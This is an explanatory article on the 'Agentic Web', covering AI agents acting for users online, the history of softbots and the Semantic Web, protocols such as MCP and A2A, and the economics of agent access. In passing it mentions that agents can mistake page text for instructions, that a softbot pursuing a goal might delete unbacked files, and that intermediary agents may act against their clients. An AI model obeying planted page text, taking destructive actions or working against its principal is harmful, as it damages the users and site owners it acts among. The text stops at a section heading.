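# The Agentic Web: AI agents acting for users online, and what they mean for the open web

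## What is the Agentic Web?

The Agentic Web is an internet in which AI agents plan and carry out tasks across sites and services on behalf of users. A person states a goal, such as booking a flight to New York next weekend within a budget, and the software searches, compares options, fills in forms and pays. The term covers some products that people already use and much that researchers only expect. In *Reflections from TPAC 2026*, de Vries (2026) reports broad consensus to form an Agentic Web Working Group at the 2026 annual meeting of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the body that publishes the web's technical standards.

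### How the open web works

Every page on the web has an address, which names a server and something stored on it. When a person types an address or clicks a link, the browser sends a request to that server. The server sends back text in HTML, the markup language of web pages, and the browser turns the text into headings, pictures and buttons. A link is another page's address inside that text. Whoever writes a page can link to any other page without its owner's permission or knowledge.

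The open web consists of pages that anyone can publish, link to and read with software of their choice, without needing permission. A closed ecosystem is a service whose owner decides who may read, link or act inside it, and with what software. A personal blog is part of the open web, while a social network that shows posts only to members, inside the company's own app, is a closed ecosystem. Over the last two decades, much of the internet has moved from open to closed. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) call the result "an archipelago of walled gardens" in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*. Many sites fall in between. For example, an airline may let anyone read its fares but have rules about what software may buy a ticket.

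The words "software of their choice" matter for what follows. Engineers call a browser a user agent, meaning software that acts for a person on the web, and the term implies that the software is on that person's side. W3C's *User Agents* (2026), a note by the consortium's Technical Architecture Group, sets out three duties that such software owes its user: protection, honesty and loyalty. Loyalty means putting the user's interests above everyone else's, including those of the software's maker and site owners. That is why a browser can strip a page down to plain text in a reader mode, or run an extension that blocks adverts, even if the page's owner would prefer otherwise. The note is only a considered opinion, since the W3C and its members do not formally endorse documents of this type.

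Other programs also request pages. A crawler fetches pages in bulk for an index, an archive or a training set. It starts with a list of addresses, fetches each page, and adds the links it finds there to the list. Salkever (2026) remarks in *The Web Is Growing a Second Interface* that the web has always been full of machines, but designers still built its pages for people to look at.

A site's owner can use robots.txt, a plain text file at a fixed place on the site, to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. Each entry names one crawler, or all of them, and lists the paths that are off limits. Confusingly, the line naming the crawler begins with "User-agent", although a crawler works for its operator and not for any reader. Compliance is voluntary, and the server will usually still send a page to a crawler that ignores the file.

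According to Pattison and colleagues, detection tools and voluntary respect for robots.txt kept automated access in order before 2024. The tools looked for signs of automation, such as a suspicious network address or an inhuman rate of requests. Most scrapers, programs that copy data from web pages, respected robots.txt and still do. But Pattison and colleagues write that early AI products such as PerplexityBot ignored it and disguised the signs that the detection tools relied on.

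Website owners tolerated search engines' crawlers because the search engines sent them visitors. A search engine copied their pages into its index, ranked them against each query and showed a list of links. Some people clicked through, and the site could then show them adverts or sell them something. The search engine earned money from advertisers, who bid for keywords and paid for each click (Yang, Ma et al., *Agentic Web*, 2025). Both incomes depended on a person looking at a page, first the page of results and then the site's own. In *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era*, Le Hegaret (2026), the W3C's head of technical strategy, sums up this informal arrangement as "crawl my content, send me visitors" and observes that AI systems have no systematic equivalent yet.

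### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is software built on a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by reading, deciding and acting. The word "agent" is much older than language models. *A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack* (de Santana and Cortiz, 2026) begins with the textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. This definition includes thermostats. Yang and colleagues use a narrower one, under which the software must perceive, reason and act autonomously to achieve goals that a user has set.

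An agent runs in a loop. The language model receives the user's goal and the current state of the task, such as the text of a web page. It produces an action, such as clicking a button, typing a date or calling a function. An ordinary program carries out the action and returns the result to the model. The loop repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or requests something from the user.

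A chatbot answers a question but leaves the user to act on the answer. It can name the cheapest flight, for example, but the user still has to buy it. W3C's *How would AI Agents change the Web platform?* describes the typical set-up, in which the model runs on a company's server and the user gives it instructions and reads its output. The same product may well work as both a chatbot and an agent, answering one question from its training and operating a browser for the next, so the distinction applies better to what the software is doing in a given task than to the product as a whole.

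An agent differs from a crawler mostly in whom it works for. Pattison and colleagues describe scrapers and similar bots as fairly simple, deterministic programs with a single function, which typically do something no human visitor could do alone, for the benefit of whoever runs them. An agent can confine itself to what its principal, the person it acts for, could do and is entitled to do. It can also weigh options and change course. But an agent choosing a restaurant may scrape reviews from many pages, or have a sub-agent do it, and those requests look much like a scraper's. An agent that opens a newspaper with its principal's subscriber password, without identifying itself, also looks the same to the newspaper's server as a malicious bot doing so.

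### Three definitions

Yang and colleagues give the most demanding definition in a July 2025 survey. Their Agentic Web is a distributed ecosystem in which autonomous software agents persistently plan, coordinate and execute tasks, can access the web's resources, and interact continuously with one another. People still use the web directly and remain its "end users", but agents are the "mid users" that do the navigating and processing. The survey names three core conditions. Agents must work as intermediaries that start and complete complex tasks autonomously. Web resources must be accessible through standardised, machine-readable interfaces, which was also the aim of the earlier Semantic Web project. Value must pass directly between agents, as well as between humans and systems.

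A year later Pattison and colleagues, a group of philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists that includes a member of the AI company Imbue, defined the agentic web more briefly, as one in which users interact with the internet largely through agents acting on their behalf. This definition requires delegation, meaning that a user authorises an agent to do what the user is entitled to do, but it doesn't require special interfaces or a second agent at the other end. On this view the agent is in effect the user's chosen browser, and a site's owner has no more right to object to it than to a user's choice of Firefox. The word "largely" implies a minimum share of use that must go through agents. Nobody has specified that share, though a web where one visit in fifty comes from an agent would not qualify.

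The most conservative picture comes from a W3C staff paper of October 2026, which is meant to start discussion among members and does not commit the consortium to anything. In it, Le Hegaret draws a human who reaches the web by two paths, a web browser and AI agents, with a link between the two. Both are user agents, and they have to "cohabit" while properly handling the user's consent, privacy and liability. His slides from the year before (Le Hegaret, 2025) had a question mark after "Agentic Web", above a description broad enough to cover nearly any decent use of AI online. The thinking has since become more definite. According to W3C's *TAG Note explained* (2026), a user agent's duties follow from its relationship with its user, regardless of how the software is built.

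Several technical papers assume that agents on the Agentic Web deal with each other as well as acting for users. In *AgentWebBench* (2026), a test of how well agents gather information together, the user's agent has no direct access to documents. It has to go through a content agent, an AI agent that a website runs to answer other agents' requests from that site's own material. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026) also separates user agents from the service agents they deal with, because once agents hand tasks to other agents across many organisations, a failure in one can spread to others, and securing each agent separately is no longer enough. If agents acted for users but never dealt with other agents, the Agentic Web would arguably be just browser automation with better software, and would hardly need a new name.

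That last argument has some force, but the survey's own examples weaken it. In Yang and colleagues' introductory example of booking a flight, one agent queries services, reads web pages and completes the purchase. It "may" coordinate with other agents, but doesn't have to. They also cite OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, which could buy the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast. An agent can do that at a shop that has no agent of its own. Read strictly, the third condition excludes the cases that made the idea plausible. De Santana and Cortiz avoid this problem, perhaps deliberately. They attribute the same three conditions to the survey, but in their version value must pass "between humans, systems, and agents", which includes a person paying a shop through an agent.

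Delegation is a better test of whether the Agentic Web exists than exchange between agents, because delegation has already begun and the test leaves open how websites will respond. Exchange between agents is a prediction about that response, and it may come true in some industries but not others. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) takes a similar view of the timing. It treats "Agentic Web" as a useful metaphor that calls for caution, and expects a near-term web where agents both use and provide services under explicit governance, well short of fully autonomous commerce between machines.

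The choice also affects who controls access. If delegation is enough, site owners don't need to build anything, because agents can read existing pages, and the dispute is over whether owners may block them. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that, by default, sites open to anonymous human visitors should also admit agents acting for humans, and that owners should block only malicious behaviour. If every request has to go through a site's own agent, as in *AgentWebBench*, the owner of that agent can shape each answer, and a reader's choice of software matters much less.

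Delegation also has a weak point, the comparison with a browser. In *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) consider it naive to treat agents simply as users. An agent is an intermediary, and economists and lawyers have long studied how intermediaries such as estate agents and insurance brokers act on incomplete information and sometimes against the client's interest. The W3C's duties do not remove this problem. The W3C note defines a user agent as software that interacts with outside websites on a person's behalf, whether or not it meets its duties, so a disloyal agent is still a user agent, even though it is failing at one of those duties.

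### Booking a flight by hand and by delegation

Booking a flight is the standard example in this literature, and a good one because it involves so many pages. The table follows a typical purchase, and its middle column marks the steps where a person used to see a page.

| Step | By hand: the page a person sees | By delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Find sellers | Search results, with adverts among them | The agent queries a search service or goes straight to travel services |
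| Describe the trip | A travel site's search form | The agent fills in the form or sends the dates and cities as data |
| Compare fares | Lists and filters, often in several tabs | The agent reads the options and drops those outside the budget |
| Check loyalty points | The airline's account page | The agent looks up the balance, if the user has given it access |
| Read the conditions | Fare details, baggage and refund rules | The agent reads them and may summarise them for the user |
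| Enter passenger details | Forms, a seat map, offers of insurance and hotels | The agent supplies stored details |
| Pay | A checkout page | The agent presents a payment credential, with or without asking first |
| Confirm | A confirmation page and an email | The agent reports that it has booked the flight |

When the traveller does the task by hand, they see a page at each of the eight steps. In the delegated version that Yang and colleagues describe, the traveller types one sentence and needs to do nothing else. An agent that operates a browser still loads the pages, so the site's owner pays to serve adverts and hotel offers that no person will look at. An agent that requests fares as data doesn't load any pages.

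A real booking of the second type took place in November 2026. FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026) covers the announcement by Booked AI, Basis Theory, Mastercard and the travel-technology firm Travelport. Booked AI's agent obtained live offers from a major airline through Travelport, in a data format called New Distribution Capability (NDC). The user looked at the flight and fare details on a conversation platform and approved the specific booking and its price. Mastercard's system tied that approval to the transaction, so that payment would stop if the two did not match. The agent paid with a token in place of the card and never received the card number, which stayed in a vault run by Basis Theory. Travelport and the airline's systems then made the booking and issued the ticket.

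So the traveller in the trial still had something to look at, though in a chat instead of on the airline's website, and still decided to buy. The evidence is also limited because the four companies have products to sell, called the transaction a demonstration, and didn't disclose the airline, the price or a public launch date. But the trial does show that an agent can search for a flight and buy a ticket using existing airline and payment systems.

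Airlines may not allow this. A day before the announcement, Campbell (2026), in *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*, reported that United Airlines believes AI agents pose security risks and may violate US Department of Transportation and Federal Aviation Administration rules. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026) describes the policy as an outright ban. Travellers can book with United through one type of user agent, the browser of their choice, but not through the other, an AI agent.

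### The three conditions as a checklist

A web can meet the three core conditions and still be closed. Agents could complete tasks, read standardised interfaces and pay one another inside an ecosystem whose owner admits only approved agents, so access needs a separate check. With that caveat, the conditions can be used to assess any product, experiment or traffic figure, starting with the November flight booking.

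1. Does the agent start and complete a complex task as an autonomous intermediary? In the trial it did nearly everything, but a person approved the booking and the amount, and any further purchase needs a new approval.
2. Can the agent reach the resource through a standardised, machine-readable interface, or does it have to work through pages meant for people? The trial used the NDC format, so it passes. Most of the web may not follow. Le Hegaret thinks it unlikely that services offering tools through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common standard for connecting agents to them, will ever be as numerous as websites.
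3. Does value pass directly from one agent to another? FinWave Japan's account mentions no agent on the airline's side, and the money went through an ordinary card payment. The trial fails the condition as Yang and colleagues wrote it and passes in the wording of de Santana and Cortiz.

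## Where did the idea come from?

Researchers were writing programs to run errands on the internet more than thirty years before an agent bought the airline ticket in November 2026. *Communications of the ACM* published several articles on intelligent agents in July 1994, including one by Pattie Maes of MIT. A year later, she told *Wired* that agents were the only solution to the complexity of the online world. She also suspected that her agent-based mail system would become a product within two years, a forecast included in Elon University's collection of predictions.

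### Softbots and shopping bots

*A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) described an agent that could already plan. Users of the Internet Softbot stated a goal in a form, which the program translated into logic. A planner then searched a library of descriptions of internet services. Each description listed the information the program needed to use the service and what the service would return or change. For example, a directory called netfind could supply a person's email address but needed the person's city or institution. To find a researcher's email address, the Softbot would search bibliographic databases for one of the researcher's technical reports, take the institution from it and pass that to netfind. If a service was down, the planner tried another way to reach the goal.

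The softbot's weakness was its library, because somebody had to write a logical description of each new service by hand. Etzioni and Weld also worried that a softbot could do damage in reaching its goal. For example, one that had to bring disk use below 90 per cent could delete files that nobody had backed up. They proposed that softbots should refuse to make destructive changes, but had not yet implemented the rule.

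Three years later the same laboratory tried to do without handwritten descriptions. In *A Scalable Comparison-Shopping Agent for the World-Wide Web*, Doorenbos, Etzioni and Weld (1997) complained that HTML defines how a page looks but includes almost no information about what it means. They doubted that any language for labelling meaning could be both rich enough to cover the web and simple enough for everyone to adopt. Their program, ShopBot, instead learned to read each shop from its ordinary pages. It found the shop's search form and submitted a nonsense product name to learn what a "not found" page looked like. Then it searched for popular products, removed the headers and footers the result pages shared, and looked for the line format that most often contained prices and product details. This took five to fifteen minutes per shop.

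Seven people who were new to online shopping then looked for the best prices on four software products. The three who used ShopBot took 13 minutes on average. Two who had only the Netscape browser's search tools took 58 minutes, and two who also had a list of shops' addresses took 112 minutes. ShopBot users generally found lower prices too, although one person with the list beat them on one product by visiting a shop that ShopBot didn't cover. Seven people are too few to measure the saving precisely. ShopBot could also shop at all ten software stores that an independent person chose, including six that its designers had never studied.

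Doorenbos and colleagues compared ShopBot with BargainFinder, an earlier agent that looked up the prices of music CDs. BargainFinder tried eight shops, and three blocked it. Crowston and MacInnes later described it as defunct in *The Effects of Market-Enabling Internet Agents on Competition and Prices*. The dispute between United Airlines and booking agents therefore has a precedent from the web's first years, when shops blocked an agent that only compared prices.

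### A common language for agents

Softbot and ShopBot worked alone, but researchers in multi-agent systems, a field that grew out of work in the late 1970s, studied how many independent programs could cooperate on a task that none could do by itself. Agents from different developers needed a common language to cooperate. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) appeared in the mid-1990s, and an industry body, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), followed with its Agent Communication Language in 1997 and 1998. *From Semantic Web and MAS to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Bliznioukov and colleagues, 2025) traces this history in detail.

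FIPA borrowed from speech-act theory, the branch of philosophy that treats utterances as actions. Every message named the act it performed, such as requesting, informing, agreeing or refusing. Other fields gave the sender, receiver, content, content language, vocabulary defining the content's terms, and type of conversation. The standard also used a formal logic of beliefs, desires and intentions to define when an agent could properly perform each act and what effect to expect. FIPA also specified the surrounding platform, including a Directory Facilitator, a register where agents could look up other agents and their services.

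JADE, a toolkit released in 2000, let researchers build groups of such agents, which negotiated contracts and searched for information together. From 2001, a project called Agentcities connected agent platforms around the world. It found that agents built by separate teams needed agreements beyond FIPA's standards before they could work together.

### Lucy, Pete and the Semantic Web

*The Semantic Web* (Berners-Lee, Hendler and Lassila, 2001) presented the idea to a general audience in *Scientific American*, twelve years after Tim Berners-Lee invented the web. The article opens with Lucy at a doctor's office, where she learns that her mother needs a specialist and then a course of physical therapy. Lucy uses a handheld browser to ask her agent to arrange the treatment. The agent gets the details from the doctor's agent and looks for providers that her mother's insurance covers, that are within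 20 miles of her home and that trusted services rate as very good or excellent. The providers' agents supply free appointment times, and Lucy's agent compares these with her schedule and that of her brother Pete, who will share the driving.

Pete doesn't like the first plan because the hospital is across town and he would be driving back in rush hour. He has his own agent search again with stricter preferences, and Lucy's agent supplies access certificates and the data it has already sorted. The new plan has a closer clinic and earlier times, but it comes with two warnings. Pete will have to move some less important appointments, and the insurer's list doesn't show the clinic under physical therapists, although the agent has verified its status by other means. Brother and sister both approve the plan.

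Berners-Lee and colleagues thought all this could work without an AI as advanced as Hal, the computer in *2001*. Their agents could be fairly simple because the pages would include their meaning in a form programs could process. The clinic's office manager, who had never studied computer science, would add this information with off-the-shelf software.

The basic unit was a statement in three parts, like the subject, verb and object of a short sentence. The Resource Description Framework (RDF), a W3C standard, defined the format. Suppose the web holds these two statements, one on the clinic's page and one on the insurer's:

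- (Dr Hartman) (works at) (the clinic)
- (the clinic) (belongs to) (the mother's insurance plan)

Each part is a unique identifier of the kind used in links, so two people who write "address" can show whether they mean the same thing. In the article's example of a mix-up, a business hires clowns to deliver birthday balloons. The clowns arrive at post offices because "address" in the customer database meant the billing address, which was often a post office box.

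Shared vocabularies, or ontologies, came next. These are files that define classes of things, the relations between them and rules for drawing conclusions. One rule might be that anyone who works at a clinic belonging to a plan is a provider in that plan. A program can combine this rule with the two statements to infer that Dr Hartman is in the mother's plan, even though no page contains that fact. If one site's vocabulary has "zip code" and another's has "postal code", a further statement can mark them as equivalent.

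An agent also needed reasons to accept an answer. It could ask another service for a proof, the chain of statements and rules behind a conclusion, and check each step. Digital signatures would show who had made each statement. Agents would find services through directories like the Yellow Pages, where services advertised what they did. In the article's illustration, *Software Agents* (2001), Lucy's agent and a service that finds providers agree on a payment for the search, a detail the story leaves out.

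### Why neither became the ordinary way to use the web

In 2006 Berners-Lee and colleagues conceded that the simple idea "remains largely unrealized", in a passage that Petrova and colleagues quote. A year later James Hendler, who co-wrote the 2001 article, argued in his column *Where Are All the Intelligent Agents?* (2007) that there had been much talk of agents but few real-world implementations. McBurney and Luck replied in *The Agents Are All Busy Doing Stuff!* (2007) that agent technologies were pervasive. Both sides may have been right. Petrova and colleagues write that agents remained largely confined to research prototypes and closed systems, so companies could have been using them internally even if people weren't using them for tasks such as finding a physiotherapist.

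Annotation was expensive because somebody had to label an enormous amount of existing text and keep the labels accurate whenever the text changed. Petrova and colleagues consider the expense less important than the lack of any incentive to do the work. In the clinic example, the manager would do the labeling, but most of the benefit would go to Lucy, the insurer and whoever sold the agents. Few people would want an agent until many sites had labels, so few patients would reach the clinic through one before then. Sites that relied on advertising had even less reason to add labels, because an agent could take the facts without showing anybody the page.

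The labels that did spread came with a clearer reward. Many sites now use Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing people, places, events and things, and search engines use these labels to show richer results. Facebook's Open Graph labels give a linked page's title, author and type. Petrova and colleagues say these partly fulfil the 2001 vision, though in specialised or centralised forms. It seems publishers will annotate a page when a large platform rewards them for it, but this falls short of a web where any agent can use any site.

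Vocabularies were another obstacle. Statements that two terms meant the same thing could connect different vocabularies, but somebody had to write and maintain those statements too. Even agents that shared a vocabulary could interpret its terms differently. Formal logic also worked poorly on pages that were incomplete, contradictory or dishonest, and it was slow at the scale of the whole web.

FIPA's agents had most of these problems and one more. They held conversations in which the meaning of a message depended on earlier ones, whereas a web server by default treats each request separately. Engineers built gateways that translated agents' messages into calls to web services and back. The gateways hid the mismatch but did not remove it, and few uses justified the effort. An agent could find and talk to others on its own platform, but the sites people used were not on it.

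### From the data and the platform into the model

Petrova and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg published their history in July 2025. They organise it around the "locus of intelligence", their term for where in a system the reasoning and planning happen.

| | FIPA agents | Semantic Web agents | Agents built on language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the intelligence is | The platform | The annotated data | The model |
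| How agents share meaning | Formal definitions of message types | Shared vocabularies | The model interprets ordinary language |
| How agents find one another | A register on the platform | Registers and known collections of data | Increasingly, a description file at a standard address |

On this account, today's protocols can be simple because the model does the hard part. MCP and A2A (Agent2Agent) send short structured messages over ordinary web connections. Agents use A2A to describe their abilities and pass tasks to one another. Petrova and colleagues regard both protocols as a direct response to the complexity of FIPA.

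The history doesn't fit neatly into the three columns. Softbot's planning and ShopBot's learning took place inside the agent, years before the Semantic Web article. Etzioni and Weld built their softbot to choose services as it went along and contrasted it with bots made for one task, although Petrova and colleagues class "softbots" with the static, single-purpose programs of the 1990s. Those early agents lacked generality. ShopBot could read a list of products only if each description stood on a single line, and it needed a new set of hints for every type of goods. Language models made the old design, with the intelligence inside the agent, work on nearly any page.

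Petrova and colleagues also give two explanations for what held the Semantic Web back. In their introduction, they blame the agents, which could not reason well enough to make the standards worth adopting. Later, they say that a central obstacle was the lack of annotated data, not the agents. The two explanations are compatible if annotation can substitute for reasoning, so that agents that reason poorly need more of the data annotated for them.

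Lucy's errand shows how much has changed. A language model can read on an ordinary page that Dr Hartman works on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, so the office manager doesn't need to label anything. It can usually tell that a zip code is a postal code. It can also use a service described in plain English, whereas Softbot needed a description in logic. These abilities remove most of the work of annotation and much of the disagreement over vocabularies.

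They do so by giving up some certainty. Softbot's planner came with a proof that, under stated assumptions, any plan it produced would achieve the goal. A Semantic Web agent could show each step behind its conclusion. A language model interprets "address" from context and will sometimes confuse a mailing address with a street address. Petrova and colleagues list hallucination and weak verifiability as drawbacks that accompany the model's flexibility. Ilin (2025), in *Converging Hypermedia, Protocols, and Knowledge Architectures*, proposes restoring some of the lost certainty by connecting agents to structured, checkable stores of facts. Ilin also notes that MCP's tool descriptions have no built-in link to the Semantic Web's vocabularies.

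Reading web pages better does little to help an agent with the rest of Lucy's errand. Her agent relies on "trusted" rating services, but a model that understands a review perfectly may still be unable to tell whether a patient wrote it. Her agent also trusts Pete's completely, which is reasonable between siblings, but a clinic would need evidence that an unknown agent acts for the patient it names. Petrova and colleagues point out that an agent may exist for only milliseconds, too short to earn a reputation. Dishonest pages have arguably become more dangerous, because a program that reads ordinary language can mistake text on a page for an instruction. In the early days of online shopping, the survey *Agent-mediated Electronic Commerce* already listed security, trust, reputation, law and payment mechanisms among the issues.

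Payment has advanced furthest. The November 2026 flight trial showed that an agent can pay a merchant through the card system once a person has approved the amount. Lucy's agent did something harder by agreeing on a price with the finder service on its own. Petrova and colleagues expect an open web of agents to need many such payments, often tiny, and consider the problem unsolved.

In 2001 the Semantic Web needed publishers to do extra work, and most had no reason to. A language model can read their pages without that work. Publishers can still refuse access, as the three CD shops did with BargainFinder, and a page that only an agent reads earns no more from adverts now than it would have then. Petrova and colleagues also see agents being confined to platforms again, in "walled garden" marketplaces run by Amazon, OpenAI and Google. A marketplace's owner can set the rules on trust and identity,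 but only for agents inside it.

### How the term took hold in 2025

The older name for the Agentic Web was "Web of Agents". Petrova and colleagues found one of its earliest uses in a 2005 paper by Yao, who used it to mean intelligent agents that would amplify the existing web by searching, recommending and buying. The phrase appeared in academic papers for decades but never became common.

Microsoft (2025) brought the newer name to a large audience on 19 May 2025 at Build, its annual conference for developers. It described an "open agentic web" in which AI agents make decisions and perform tasks for users or organisations. Microsoft announced support for MCP across its products and joined the protocol's steering committee. It also introduced NLWeb, a project that lets a website answer questions in ordinary language. Microsoft predicted that NLWeb could do for the agentic web what HTML had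 done for the original web. Owners of sites with NLWeb could also choose to make them reachable through MCP.

"Open" referred mainly to these protocols. The same announcement presented Azure, GitHub and Windows as the best places to build agents, and VentureBeat's *Microsoft announces over 50 AI tools to build the agentic web* (2025) described a strategy to put Microsoft at the centre of the new web. To address the identity problem, Microsoft's own directory, Entra, would automatically give an identity to every agent that developers made with two of the company's tools. This helps a company keep track of its own agents but gives a clinic no information about an agent from elsewhere. In this respect, Entra resembles FIPA's platforms more than the web.

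Academic papers followed that summer. Petrova and colleagues kept the old name. Ten weeks after Build, Yang and colleagues offered what they called a formal definition of the "Agentic Web" and cited the Luxembourg history among its forerunners. Their definition does not include Microsoft's word "open".

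## What does the research literature say will change?

Several later papers take their framework from the July 2025 survey by Yang and seventeen colleagues at universities in China, Britain and the United States. The survey divides the web's history into three overlapping eras and projects the third one forward in a "forecasting-style analysis".

| | PC web | Mobile web | Agentic Web |
|---|---|---|---|
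| How people reach things | Search | Recommendation | Delegated action |
| What the user does | Types queries and browses | Scrolls through a feed | States a goal |
| What sellers compete for | Clicks | Time and engagement | Selection by agents |
| Where revenue comes from | Search adverts | Targeted adverts and online sales | Fees for each use of a service, adverts aimed at agents |
| Typical measures | Click-through rate, cost per click | Conversion rate, time spent, cost per thousand views | Number of uses, relevance of the service, rate of successful responses |

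In this history, each of the first two eras began when people had too much to look through. Hand-sorted directories couldn't keep up with the growing web, so search engines took over. Google's PageRank treated links as votes for a page's importance, and its advertising auction charged each winner the next-highest bid. Later, people posted far more than anyone could search through, often from phones with small screens, and recommender systems began choosing for them. Yang and colleagues attribute the third era to different causes, namely language models that can break up a task and use outside tools, and users' growing willingness to delegate. The first two eras show that a new way of finding things can bring a new advertising market, but they don't show that a third such market will follow.

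The survey also describes the Agentic Web in three dimensions, each of which depends on the one before. Intelligence covers understanding, planning and learning. Interaction covers finding services and other agents during a task and communicating with them through protocols such as MCP and A2A. Economics covers buying, selling and allocating resources without a person's direct input. To reserve a table for dinner, an agent needs intelligence to work out which evening suits its user, interaction to reach the restaurant's booking system, and economics to pay a deposit. The restaurant must also accept bookings from agents, which none of the three dimensions covers. Yang and colleagues discuss governance, but mainly as a question of liability, transparency and security among agents that already have access.

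### From a ranking to a sequence of decisions

Yang and colleagues expect three changes in the algorithms behind the web, beginning with information retrieval, the field that produced search engines. A classic retrieval system gives every document a score against the query and returns the documents in order of score. One of the oldest methods, TF-IDF, counts how often each query word appears in a document and gives more weight to words that are rare in the whole collection:

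$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{w\in q}\text{tf}(w,d)\cdot\log\frac{N}{\text{df}(w)}$$

Here $\text{tf}(w,d)$ is the number of times word $w$ appears in document $d$, $N$ is the number of documents, and $\text{df}(w)$ is the number that contain $w$.

Suppose Jane searches a collection of 1,000 pages for "restaurant Shanghai view". "Restaurant" and "view" each appear on 100 pages and "Shanghai" on 10. With base-10 logarithms, the weights are 1 for both "restaurant" and "view" and 2 for "Shanghai".

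| Page | "restaurant" | "Shanghai" | "view" | TF-IDF score | Score with repetition damped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide to Shanghai hotels | 3 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 4.2 |
| Review of a Paris restaurant | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2.9 |
| A Shanghai restaurant's own page | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4.0 |

The Paris review ranks above the Shanghai restaurant because it repeats two of the words. The last column uses an idea from BM25, a later formula in which each repetition of a word adds less than the one before (here, a count of $c$ becomes $2c/(c+1)$). This moves the Shanghai restaurant up to second place. But no adjustment of this kind can show Jane whether the restaurant has a free table on Friday.

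Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Agentic Information Retrieval*, start from what Jane wants to be true at the end. Weinan Zhang, the paper's first author, is also a corresponding author of the Agentic Web survey, so the two works share a point of view. The paper uses this notation:

- $s_t$ is the "information state" at step $t$. It includes what the user knows and wants, and facts such as whether a table is booked.
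- $a_t$ is the system's action at that step, such as searching, asking a question or calling a booking service.
- $\pi(a|s)$ is the policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. In practice it is a language model with memory and planning added.
- $p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)$ is the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action.
- $\tau=\{s_0,a_0,\ldots,s_{T-1},a_{T-1},s_T\}$ is the trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions.
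- $s_*$ is the user's target state, and $r(s_*,\tau)$ is a score for how well the trajectory reached it.

The goal is to find the policy whose trajectories have the highest average score:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[r(s_*,\tau)\right],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot|s_t),\quad s_{t+1}\sim p(\cdot|s_t,a_t)$$

Jane comes from one of the paper's case studies, in which an assistant plans her trip and books dinner. In a slightly adapted version, she asks for "somewhere with a view for dinner on Friday":

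1. In $s_0$ the agent has only her request. It reads her calendar.
2. In $s_1$ it knows she will be in Shanghai. It asks what food she would like.
3. In $s_2$ it knows she wants Sichuan food. It runs a search like the one above.
4. In $s_3$ it has a ranked list. It asks the first suitable restaurant for a table at seven.
5. In $s_4$ it knows that restaurant is full. It tries the next one.
6. In $s_5$, the final state, Jane has a reservation and the details are in her calendar.

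If $r$ is 1 for a reservation that fits the request and 0 otherwise, a policy that succeeds in eight runs out of ten has an expected score of 0.8. Zhang and colleagues would also measure the running time, the amount of text the model processes and the number of exchanges with the user. They are wary of comparing a run with a recorded run treated as correct, because an agent can reach the same reservation in several ways.

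All of classic search fits inside the third step, so Zhang and colleagues call it a special case of their formulation, with states limited to lists of documents and actions limited to filtering a fixed collection. This is true, but their formulation is a Markov decision process, from reinforcement learning, and almost any task with a goal can be described as one. Their perspective paper argues from case studies, not experiments.

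The state is a weak point in the formula. The policy takes it as an input, but it is supposed to include the user's "comprehensive cognitive state", which no system can observe. *ICA* (2026), a paper on training agents to look for information, defines the state more modestly as the user's query plus a record of the agent's reasoning, actions and results so far. Its agent has only three actions: search, fetch and answer.

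For the open web, it matters more who controls each part of the formula. The agent's developer can improve $\pi$, but the restaurant controls part of $p$ and decides whether "book a table" is an available action. Zhang and colleagues note that an agent without access to an airline's reservation interface may find flights but can't book one. A better policy won't help unless the agent has another route, such as the page meant for people.

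Records of real searches show agents that are less resourceful than those Yang and colleagues describe, which work out what information they need, when to get it and how. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14.44 million requests that outside agents sent to DeepResearchGym, an open search service for research, between June and December 2025. Agents did persist more than people, as about 48 per cent of their sessions consisted of a single query, compared with 78 per cent in earlier logs of people's searches. But agents changed the number of documents they requested in only 1.35 per cent of sessions. In a large sample of longer sessions, about a third of follow-up queries nearly duplicated the previous query, and these mostly returned the same documents. Agents broadened their search in only 9 per cent of follow-ups.

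The logs don't record whether an agent succeeded, so some of the repetition may have been careful checking. The requests came from only 558 network addresses and searched fixed snapshots of the web. Still, it's hard to see much adaptive planning in the requests, at least from the agents of 2025.

Agents also use what they find differently from people. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) describes an experiment in which high-ranking passages that lacked the answer made a model less accurate, while adding random passages improved its accuracy by up to 35 per cent in some configurations. A person would be unlikely to react in either way, so a search ranking tuned on people's clicks could be wrong for an agent.

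Yang and colleagues go further and expect agents to rely less on web pages, because models absorb so much of the web during training. That may hold for settled facts, but not for current information such as which restaurant tables are free on Friday, which isn't in any model's training data.

### From recommending to planning

A recommender system chooses each suggestion separately. Collaborative filtering, the classic method, suggests a restaurant to Jane because people with similar past choices liked it. It might also suggest a show she would enjoy, even if the show starts across town before dinner ends. Yang and colleagues expect agents to replace such suggestions with plans whose steps have to fit together. Their examples include ReAct, which alternates written reasoning with actions and revises its plan as results come in, and Plan-and-Act, in which one model writes the plan and a second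 carries it out. This part of the forecast has experimental support, since ReAct did better than earlier methods at answering questions and making decisions, and Plan-and-Act did better at long web-navigation tasks.

A planner still needs somebody to recommend candidates. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026) revises the survey on this point. It assumes that recommendations go to a user and an agent who share the decision to varying degrees. Jane might want to pick the restaurant herself but leave the taxi to her agent. The restaurant's listing then has to appeal to her and give the agent structured facts, such as opening hours, that it can check against the rest of the plan.

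### From one agent to many

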